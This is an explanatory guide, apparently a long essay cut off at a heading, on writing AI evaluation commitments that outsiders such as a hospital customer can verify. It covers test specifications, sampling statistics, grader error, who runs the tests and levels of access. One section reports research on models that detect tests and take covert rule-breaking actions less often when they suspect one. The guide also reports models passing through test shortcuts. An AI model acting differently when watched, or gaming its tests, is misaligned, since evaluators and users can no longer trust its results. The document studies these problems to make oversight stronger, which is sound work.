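# Writing AI evaluation commitments that a party without model access can verify

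## What an evaluation commitment is and why outsiders struggle to check it

An evaluation commitment is an AI developer's promise to test a specified model in a specified way and to act on the result. Developers make these promises to customers, regulators and the public. The counterparty, meaning anyone who is owed the promise or relies on it, can seldom run the tests because the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The developer also keeps most of its testing records private. A commitment's value therefore depends on its wording and on how much of it an outsider can verify.

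Suppose a hospital group licenses a language model from its developer. The hospital's software sends questions to an interface on the developer's servers, and nurses use the answers to draft replies to patients who ask about their medicines. One clause of the licence reads, "The developer tests the model for harmful medical advice and repairs it if it fails." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives false medical information as an example of the failures that developers already need to prevent.

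The hospital can put any question to the model, keep its own record of bad answers and read whatever the developer publishes. It cannot see the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, so it cannot directly tell whether the model it uses in March is the one the developer tested in January. It also cannot see versions that the developer has not released, including the one that will replace the current model next month. The hospital can use the model only with its safeguards in place, such as the filters that block many bad answers before they reach a nurse, so it cannot find out which answers would get through if those filters failed. The developer also keeps the test logs, which hold the questions, answers and scores.

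An outsider who can only use the product can therefore check less than one with model access, which is the ability to run the promised tests on the promised model. Suppose the hospital puts 500 questions about drug doses to the interface and gets ten dangerous answers. It has learned something about the product on that day, but it does not know whether the developer ran its own test, or on which version. The ten answers may not be a breach either, because the developer promised to test the model and repair it after a failed test, and a model can pass a reasonable test and still get ten questions in 500 badly wrong.

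Brundage and colleagues observe that published information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers who show outsiders more tend to do so under one-off private contracts, and they have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

### Three instruments

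The hospital's clause is part of a supply contract. The developer owes the promise to the hospital, which pays for the service and can bring a claim if the developer breaks it. The patients, who would be hurt by a bad answer, are usually not parties to the contract. The developer and the customer can agree on almost any wording, although a small customer may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

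A frontier safety policy, by contrast, is a document in which a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for (help with cyberattacks, for instance) and what it will do if it finds them. The developer makes this promise to the public, writes the text alone and can usually amend it alone. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses having independent outsiders assess whether companies follow these policies, because stakeholders may find this hard to know. It also lists drawbacks of such reviews, including new information security risks and damage to the company's reputation. Even if the hospital approves of its supplier's policy, the policy may not cover drug doses.

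In a conformity assessment, the maker of a product has a duty to the state to show, before selling it, that it meets requirements set by the legislator. In the European Union, makers assess some products themselves but must take others to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments. A hospital that buys an assessed product relies on the assessment, though it did not commission it and will probably never see the evidence.

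### What a party knows and what it can prove

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court, regulator or arbitrator. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) credits the distinction to a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Hart later used his own book as an example. Anyone can read it and judge its quality, but neither Hart nor the publisher could easily prove in court that it met an agreed standard, so his royalties depend on sales.

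Parties can sometimes make a contract work even when it depends on facts that no court can see. In the model of Rubinstein and Wolinsky, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before either knows what the goods will be worth to them. Both later learn the two values, but no outsider does. The contract sets out a series of announcements and challenges that lead to the price the parties intended, and a court can enforce each step without knowing the values. This works because each side knows the truth and can challenge a false announcement. The hospital cannot challenge a test score in this way, because only the developer has seen it. In the textbook case, both parties can observe the relevant fact but a court cannot verify it, whereas here the hospital cannot even observe the score.

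Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, object to sorting facts into those a court can verify and those it cannot. A civil court relies on evidence from two self-interested parties rather than investigating for itself, and it needs only to find one version more likely than the other. In their example, a seller can finish an item with ordinary veneer or, for $200 more, with premium veneer, which raises the buyer's value by $400. The contract calls for premium veneer and sets damages at $400. The court holds a seller who used ordinary veneer liable only 75% of the time, and it sometimes wrongly holds a seller who used premium veneer liable too. If that second error happens less than 25% of the time, using premium veneer cuts the seller's expected damages from $300 to under $100. The saving exceeds the extra $200 cost,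 so the seller keeps the promise.

By the same reasoning, a developer that ran its test must have a much better chance of proving it than a developer that did not, though the proof need not be certain. Detailed logs made at the time help, because an honest developer can produce them with little extra work, while a dishonest one has to invent them. But as Scott and Triantis point out, the party that sues normally has to prove the breach, even though the other side has better access to the facts. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents, narrows that disadvantage, but the hospital would still have to start the lawsuit with little more than its ten bad answers.

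### Checking only when it is worth the cost

If checking is expensive, the parties will want to do it rarely. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when they should check. In the model, one party knows how a venture turned out, and the other learns it only if somebody pays for an audit. The two agree beforehand on the payments and on which outcomes call for an audit. The payment must be the same for every unaudited outcome, because otherwise the informed party would claim whichever one required the smallest payment. For an audited outcome, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed sum, or the informed party would never ask for an audit. Under the model's assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for audits only when the outcome is below some cut-off.

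That is roughly how a loan works. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the lender inspects the borrower's books only after a default. Insurance with a deductible works similarly. The policyholder covers small losses without filing a claim, and the insurer pays for an inspection only when a claim comes in.

The same logic applies to model testing, except that the favorable reports are the ones to audit. A lender audits borrowers who say they can't repay, because a dishonest borrower would say the same. A dishonest developer would instead report that its model passed, so auditing only the reported failures would catch nobody. Auditing every reported pass, however, could mean auditing nearly every test.

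Townsend shows, in an example with two possible outcomes, that random audits can keep reports honest at a lower cost than auditing every bad report. In a hypothetical version of the hospital's case, falsely reporting a pass saves the developer $2 million in repairs, and getting caught costs it $10 million. If an audit always exposes the lie, a one-in-five chance of an audit cancels the expected gain from lying, and any higher chance creates an expected loss. The hospital, or an auditor acting for many customers, could therefore leave most passes unaudited.

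Townsend's model assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, but an audit of an AI company may not. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out material deception by the company. If an audit catches only half the lies, the required audit rate in the example doubles to two in five reported passes. The hospital's own file of bad answers can help, because a cluster of dangerous replies is a reason to examine a reported pass more closely.

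### Precise rules and broad standards

"Tests the model for harmful medical advice" is a standard, a broad requirement whose details somebody must fill in later. A rule would set those details now, with a version number, a set of questions and a passing score. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two for laws and finds that rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to interpret and to apply afterwards. Where people can easily work out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it.

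Scott and Triantis apply the comparison to contracts. Choosing vague terms over precise ones lets the parties postpone effort from drafting to a lawsuit that may never happen, which is why vague terms are common. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 4,328 contained the phrase "best efforts". If a dispute over such a phrase reaches court, the judge has to find a benchmark. When the brewer Falstaff bought the brands and distribution network of a rival, Ballantine, it agreed to pay the seller 50 cents for each barrel sold and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. The seller later sued, and the judge measured Falstaff's efforts against the sales of two comparable brewers.

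A judge could do that because beer sales were on record. A developer's efforts to find harmful medical advice are not as easy to measure when the comparable tests are in other companies' private files. A counterparty without model access therefore has a strong reason to push for precision.

Precise terms can also fail, because the measure they name may stop reflecting what it was chosen to measure. Eastern Air Lines bought jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to one published figure for crude oil. Government regulation in the 1970s meant that the figure no longer tracked the market, and the court declined to substitute another. A named set of medical questions could similarly become a poor measure if the questions leaked into the model's training data and the model began to pass from memory. Scott and Triantis suggest naming a specific measure and providing for a replacement if it fails.

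They also distinguish three levels at which parties can set a condition, and the hospital's clause could use any of them. The duty to repair could depend on a piece of evidence, such as a named laboratory's signed report that the model failed; on an event, such as a score below a stated mark; or on a vague quality, such as the model being unsafe for use with patients. The hospital can check for the signed report without access to the model. But the report is also the furthest of the three from what the hospital cares about, which is whether patients come to harm, and a laboratory can be careless or test the wrong thing. Much of the difficulty in drafting evaluation commitments comes from this tradeoff between what is easy to check and what matters.

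### Four questions a checker may ask

"Did the developer keep its promise?" bundles together four questions that call for different evidence.

An outsider might be able to use logs, invoices or a witness to establish whether the developer ran the test, without having to make a judgment about medicine or AI.

The developer may have tested the wrong model. It may have run every question honestly on a January version and then changed the model that the nurses use, or tested the model with filters that the hospital's interface lacks. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A checker therefore has to connect the system tested to the one in service, which the hospital cannot do alone because it sees only answers.

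An outsider may also be unable to tell whether the test was a good one. Fifty easy questions about headaches would satisfy the wording of the hospital's clause. A pharmacist could see the weakness by reading the questions, without access to the model, but the developer has a reason to keep them private because a published test is easier to train for. Even a well-built test can have little relevance to the hospital's patients, for example if it covers adults and the hospital treats children.

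The hospital can gather some evidence of its own about whether the developer acted on the result. If it knows which questions the model failed, it can ask them again through the interface after the repair. Better answers would show that the developer changed something, though perhaps only for those questions. If the developer never reports the failure, the hospital does not know there is anything to check.

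Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a developer could prove that it ran a test on the right model, but the test could still be worthless.

A workable commitment has to deal with all four, but the hospital's fifteen-word clause leaves nearly everything open. It does not identify the model, the test or the passing score. It also does not specify who runs the test, how much of the method and results the hospital may see, or what technical proof would tie the result to the model in service. It does not define "fails", which is the trigger, the fact that obliges the developer to act, or specify what notice the hospital gets and how soon. If the promise also appears in a safety policy or follows from a law, somebody has to check compliance on behalf of people who signed no contract. The clause also leaves enforcement open, including who may bring a claim, what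 they have to prove, and what they get if they succeed.

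## Naming the model, the test and the passing score

The hospital and the developer could close many of the gaps in their clause by attaching a test specification, which fixes the model version, tasks, tools, attempts, scoring and passing score. Testers already publish much of this alongside their results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on outside tests give the model and its settings, the tools, the safeguards, the budget, the number of attempts and the checks for invalid results. A commitment needs to state the same details before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, the developer can choose them later to suit itself.

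### The model and what surrounds it

A product name can cover more than one model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two saved versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The older version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the difference is real, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed. A developer that had promised to test "Claude Mythos Preview" could have met that commitment by testing either version.

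The specification can instead name a file hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model file that changes if any number in the file changes. The hospital cannot calculate the hash itself, and showing that the running service uses that file requires technical proof, but the hash gives an auditor one exact file to look for.

The same model file can perform differently depending on how a company runs it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that openly available models got different scores on the same questions when run through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short. One did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Unless the specification fixes this setting, a developer could test its model at the highest level and sell the hospital the model at a cheaper setting.

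A developer could also get around the commitment through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. If the system prompt used in the test told the model to refer every dose question to a pharmacist, the model would pass because it would never state a wrong dose. The result would not show what answers the nurses get under a different prompt. The specification should therefore contain the exact prompt that the hospital's software sends.

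Test scores also depend on the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. If the developer tests the model with a searchable drug database that the nurses' version lacks, the test covers a better product than the one the hospital bought.

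Finally, the specification has to include whether the safeguards are on or off during the test. The hospital wants to know how often a dangerous answer reaches a nurse, so the test should use the same filter settings as the hospital's own service. A second run with the filters off would show how much the result depends on them. If a developer promises that a model lacks some dangerous ability, the filters should be off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

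### Effort and attempts

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do. A brief or half-hearted effort can miss an ability the model has. OpenAI cites an AI Security Institute test in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that promised to test for hacking ability without naming a budget could stop at 10 million tokens and truthfully report the lower score.

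*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) warns that outside testers often get limited access and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. A specification can set a minimum budget and a minimum number of working days. But OpenAI points out that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. For the hospital, a reasonable effort might include misspelled questions and patients who keep pressing for a dose, but not weeks of work by professional hackers.

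The number of attempts affects what counts as a failure. When the AI Security Institute first tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack, the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Those results would require a developer to act if it had promised to do so when the model "can complete" the attack, but not if it had promised to do so when the model "reliably completes" it. The hospital faces the same choice. If each answer to a question has a 1% chance of being dangerous, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. The specification must say whether the developer counts dangerous answers or questions that produced at least one.

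Developers often change the number of attempts between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the writer of OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, notes that Anthropic averaged 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Averaging more attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, so the changes didn't necessarily favor any model. But a developer that picks the number after seeing the results can choose whichever number happens to give the highest score.

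### A cyber test and its conditions

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a result whose meaning depends on the test conditions. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulation of a small company. Its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

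The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start.

The test measured what the models could do with the safeguards off, and the institute cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. A promise about the public product would need a different test. The test also had no defenders, so the finding applies only to networks that nobody is actively watching. A bank with a round-the-clock security team cannot infer its own risk directly from the result.

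The setup error raises a drafting problem because it was accidental. Suppose a developer had promised to act, perhaps by giving its model OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk, if the model solved Zero Energy under stated conditions. The developer could argue that, because of the error, the promised test never took place. A specification should say what happens if the tester makes a mistake. It could require the tester to disclose the error and explain which way it probably pushed the result, since an error that makes a test easier casts doubt on a success but not on a failure. It could also require the tester to repeat the affected runs if the error might have changed the outcome.

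### The questions

Developers that report scores on the same test have not always used the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI used 477 of them, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on 484 because the other 16 did not run reliably on its computers. Epoch AI calculates that omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points and expects the real effect to be far smaller.

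A difference of that size hardly matters when models score around 80%, but it could decide whether a model passes the hospital's test. A 1% limit on 500 questions allows five failures. A developer free to drop 16 questions for technical reasons could drop only questions its model got wrong. The specification can prevent this by requiring that any dropped question count as a failure unless the tester recorded a reason before seeing the model's answer.

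The questions also need to resemble what patients ask. The hospital has records of those questions, which the developer may not have. The hospital could require the tester to draw the test questions at random from last year's messages, with names removed and a fixed share about children or patients with kidney disease.

### The passing score

Suppose the developer now promises that the model gives a dangerous answer to at most 1% of the prompts. No finite test can establish the rate exactly, so the parties have to decide how often they will accept a wrong result. If a model fails each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing a test of *n* prompts with at most *c* failures is

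$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The expression in large parentheses is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* prompts fail. If the test allows no failures, only the first term remains and the formula becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 prompts and a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 prompts, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 3,000 prompts, up to 20 failures allowed |
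|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Both tests protect the hospital reasonably well against a model that only just reaches the 1% limit, and even better against a worse one. But the short test is much more likely to fail a model that is well within the limit. A model with half the permitted failure rate fails it 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time. This gives the developer good reason to refuse the clause or look for a way around it. Using ten times as many prompts largely solves the problem, but someone has to write and grade them.

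The longer test allows 20 failures rather than 30, which is 1% of 3,000, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 55% of the time if 30 were allowed. To rule out most models that exceed the promised rate, the hospital needs a passing score stricter than that rate.

The hospital can also compare its own records with a stated rate. In the earlier example, it got ten dangerous answers to 500 questions. If the true rate were 1%, ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time. This result is a good reason to ask for an audit, but it does not prove a breach, because the hospital's questions may have been harder than those in the specification.

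### Prompts that fail together

The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent trial. A tester might instead reach 3,000 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 300 questions. A model that gets the safe dose of a drug wrong in one version is likely to get it wrong in several others, so the failures come in clusters.

In the extreme case, the model gets either all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong. The allowance of 20 failures then covers two whole questions, and a bad model with a 1% failure rate passes about 42% of the time instead of 3.5%, even though the developer has followed the specification.

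Real clusters are usually less extreme. To estimate how many independent prompts a clustered test is equivalent to, statisticians divide the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and *ρ* measures how strongly prompts in a cluster fail together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. With ten versions of each question and a *ρ* of 0.5, 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to require 3,000 distinct questions. Otherwise the parties can set the passing score by simulation, drawing whole clusters at random instead of single prompts. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) likewise resamples the unit that matches the design of the test.

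### Mistakes by the grader

Pharmacists would need many hours to read 3,000 answers, so developers often use another language model to grade them. That grader can miss dangerous answers and flag safe ones. If a share *p* of the answers is dangerous, and the grader flags a share *s* of the dangerous answers and a share *f* of the safe ones, then it flags a share *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all the answers.

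Small grading errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. If a lenient grader misses half the dangerous answers and raises no false alarms, a model with a 1% failure rate appears to have a 0.5% rate and passes the longer test 92% of the time. If a grader flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never fails appears to fail 1% of the time and passes that test only about 3.5% of the time. If the specification does not name the grader, the developer can pick a lenient one.

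Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction to recover the true rate from the flagged one. The hospital's corrected failure rate is the flagged share minus *f*, divided by *s* − *f*. The tester estimates *s* and *f* from a set of answers that people have also graded. But in one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 human-graded answers to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. That range may be narrow enough for comparing chatbots, but it is ten times the hospital's limit.

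It is cheaper to have pharmacists check every flagged answer, which removes most false alarms, and to measure separately how often the grader misses answers they already know are dangerous. If the grader catches 80% of those, the parties can lower the number of confirmed failures allowed from 20 to 15. A model that fails 1% of the time then has about a 3.4% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has about an 84% chance.

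The known dangerous answers should come from the model under test. Fiedler scored graders on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, a correction that assumed answers from both models were graded equally well gave the wrong model as the more accurate one, with high confidence. A grader that pharmacists checked in January may therefore need checking again when a new model arrives in March.

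Human review can also catch models that pass by cheating. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes relied on shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

### What counts as a material change

A material change is one large enough to require new tests or notice. Outsiders can check for one if the contract defines it as a list of events. For example, a change could be material if the hash of the model file no longer matches the one in the specification, or if the developer has altered the system prompt, the tools, the filters, or the settings for reasoning and answer length. An auditor can then compare the current configuration with the tested one without deciding whether the difference is dangerous.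 If the contract instead covers any change "likely to affect safety", the developer gets to judge its own changes.

Such a list will also catch harmless changes, like a corrected typo in the system prompt. Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive and would discourage the developer from making small improvements. The amount of re-testing can instead depend on the type of change. A new model file could require all 3,000 prompts before any nurse uses it. Any other listed change could require 300 fresh prompts, with up to three failures allowed. A model that still fails on 0.5% of prompts would pass this shorter test about 93% of the time, while one whose failure rate had risen to 3% would fail it about 98% of the time.

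The shorter test would often miss a smaller decline, however. A model that had slipped from 0.5% to 1% would still pass about 65% of the time, and several small changes could add up. A full test every six months, whether or not anything on the list has happened, limits how long such a decline can go unnoticed. The contract should also say who pays for a new test when the hospital changes how it uses the model. For example, if the hospital starts using it for questions about children, an old result based on adults no longer covers the service.

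Changes to the test need similar treatment. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, computing environment and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, so it gave the test a new version number, 2.0.0, and reran key models. For later changes that it did not expect to affect scores, its version log shows smaller increments to the version number. Without version numbers, a developer could present a gain from an easier test as an improvement in its model. Running the same model on the old and new versions would show how much of the gain came from the test.

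### When the test wears out

SWE-bench Verified also shows the risk of committing to one test for too long. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem, and many developers adopted it. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often because the automated checks rejected correct repairs. The audit deliberately targeted tasks that were likely to be flawed, and the roughly 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the full set.

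The other problem was that models had memorized parts of the test. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions, which meant the models had been trained on that material. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed". The bad checks lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so meeting a contract's required score of 80% would no longer have given the buyer much evidence of a model's ability.

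Naming a successor test in advance might not have helped. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, after auditing that test as well, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A contract that switched automatically from the old test to the new one would have replaced one faulty test with another.

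These failures support a serious objection to precise specifications. A developer has a reason to train for the test that decides whether it has kept its promise, and the test questions can leak. A broad duty to provide safe answers avoids this because it has no set questions that a developer could train on or that could leak.

Scott and Triantis advise naming a measure and providing for its replacement. Applied here, this suggests that the parties can agree on a fixed procedure for producing questions and let the questions themselves change. An organisation independent of the developer could use that procedure to write 1,000 new questions each year and keep them hidden until the test. Comparing results on old and new questions would also help to detect whether a model has learned the old ones. If it fails 0.2% of the old questions but 1.5% of equally difficult new ones, it probably has.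 The drawback of hidden questions is that the hospital cannot inspect them either and has to trust whoever writes them.

The contract should also state when a test should be retired, such as when there is a large gap between scores on old and new questions or when an audit finds more than a set share of the questions faulty. Euro NCAP, which has published car crash test ratings since 1997, offers a precedent. It has changed its tests many times and, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out, it documents the changes and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. For the hospital, running the outgoing and incoming tests on the same model would help the parties set a new passing score of similar difficulty.

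If the parties cannot agree on a successor test, an expert they named at signing can choose one. The contract could require that test to meet a minimum standard, such as the one Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*: published audit results, a list of hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The expert could also consult Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch AI project to audit test quality, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October (Stewart, 2026).

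Letting an expert choose the test brings back some of the discretion that a precise specification was meant to remove, but the expert doesn't decide whether the developer kept its promise. The procedure also can't start until someone notices a problem. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it. If the hospital's questions leaked the day after a yearly refresh, the developer could pass with memorized answers for almost a year.

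## Who runs the tests

The hospital and the developer can agree on every line of a test specification and still disagree about who should run the tests. The tester decides how hard to probe the model and whether a bad result was a real failure or a technical fault. Under some arrangements, the tester also decides how much of this to tell the hospital.

| Who runs the tests | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who may publish | What the hospital learns |
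|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Every version, filters on or off | The developer | Whatever the developer reports |
| The customer | The customer | The product on sale, filters on | The customer, if its contract allows | How the product behaved during the test |
| An evaluator that the developer hires | The developer | Usually questions and answers only, often for a week or so | Depends on the contract | A summary, or the evaluator's own report |
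| An embedded team | The developer chooses; some teams take no payment | Similar to an employee's | The team, after any redactions | How the company works in the areas the team examined |
| A government institute | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to give | The institute | Results on the risks the government chose |

The developer can run the best test because it has every version of the model and can switch the filters off. But it also has the most to lose if the model fails. Random audits, as in Townsend's model, could keep the developer honest for less than paying an outsider to run every test.

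If the hospital runs the test itself, it can keep the questions secret until it first uses them, when they pass through the developer's servers. Charnock and Casper warn that limits on how many questions a user may send to a commercial product can leave too few answers for a reliable result. The hospital can address this with a contract that allows 3,000 extra questions. Labor is a larger problem, because pharmacists who spend two minutes on each answer would need 100 hours. Other hospitals would also learn nothing unless this one published its results.

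Hiring an evaluator spreads that cost, but a developer that hires one also sets the terms. Charnock and Casper report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. They also say OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Readers of METR's report had to take OpenAI's word for that. An evaluator that hopes for more work also has a reason to soften bad news. Notified bodies face the same conflict, since manufacturers choose and pay them.

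A government institute doesn't depend on developers for fees. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters along with details of known weaknesses. But developers have mostly given outsiders access voluntarily, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. An institute also chooses what to test, which may not be what a particular reader needs. For example, the Zero Energy results are valuable to a bank's security team but contain nothing about drug doses.

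### Models that can tell they are in a test

Access matters more if models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), from Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in detecting deception by AI models, collects evidence that they do. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written, in their reasoning before answering, that they might be in a test.

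To test whether the suspicion changes behavior, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed the passages in which o3 suspected a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider who could only observe the unedited model would have seen covert actions at little more than half the rate measured with the suspicion removed.

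Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes, small detectors that pick out particular ideas in a model's internal activity. The probes found unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, while the model voiced suspicion at a rate of 0.8%. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of unspoken suspicion 16% of the time.

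A model can also become more likely to mention that it is being tested as training goes on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that o3 did this 2% of the time at the start of one training stage and over 20% of the time later. The paper adds that bad behavior can become visible partway through training and then disappear from view, so a test of the finished model misses it.

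Whether a model can recognize a test matters more for some promises than for others. A model that lacks information about a drug's safe dose will probably get it wrong whether or not it detects a test. Recognition is a bigger threat to promises about a model's tendencies, such as not deceiving its users, or about dangerous abilities it could hide by underperforming. The hospital has an advantage over professional testers here because it can mix test questions, written like real patients' messages, into its normal traffic, where little would reveal that they are tests.

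Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that models always recognize tests and that this always affects results obtained from outside. The o3 experiment alone cannot support such a strong claim. Apollo Research also tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from the access it asks for. Still, some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's examination of its own models, which an outsider with ordinary access could not have done.

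Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee that tests will detect its problems either. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in one of the company's own experimental models, even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated hacking attack.

### How much access to ask for

Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. For example, if a developer can suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested during its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get at least the model's full written reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes internally), versions with weaker safeguards, and the ability to train it further on their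 own data.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and Casper try to define it using three levels of access.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model before its release and read its written reasoning. They can also turn off its filters, try a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and see basic information such as the system prompt. The hospital has less access than Level 1 provides. Charnock and Casper consider Level 1 the minimum under the Code and suggest it for small updates and low-risk models.

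Level 2 also lets the evaluator use its own data to train the model further, and see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Those probabilities make tests more precise because the evaluator can see how likely an answer is without asking for it hundreds of times. The developer also describes its own testing methods in detail. Level 3 adds access to the model's activations, the filters as separate programs, and the full internal test reports. When Charnock and Casper wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this kind of access with a closed model.

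Evaluators get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, and more at Level 3. Extra time also lets the developer keep changing the model while the evaluators work, so they may test something quite different from the released version. Naming the file hash in the specification would expose the difference.

The two proposals differ on whether state-of-the-art access includes full access to activations. The Code recognizes three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and Casper match these to their three levels, and under their proposal full access to activations goes beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research wants regulators to treat it as part of the state of the art. A developer that has promised "state-of-the-art access" could therefore cite Charnock and Casper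 to justify refusing full access to activations, and its critics could cite Apollo Research in response.

Security is the main argument for caution. With deeper access, a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak a filter's weak points or help a competitor copy the model. Charnock and Casper think developers can already manage these risks at Level 2, for instance by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers.

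The levels are useful to a counterparty mainly as wording for the contract. If the contract promises "Access Level 2 for at least 20 business days" and attaches the definition, the evaluator can state in one sentence whether the developer kept that promise, whereas nobody outside can tell whether access was "appropriate".

### Evaluators inside the company

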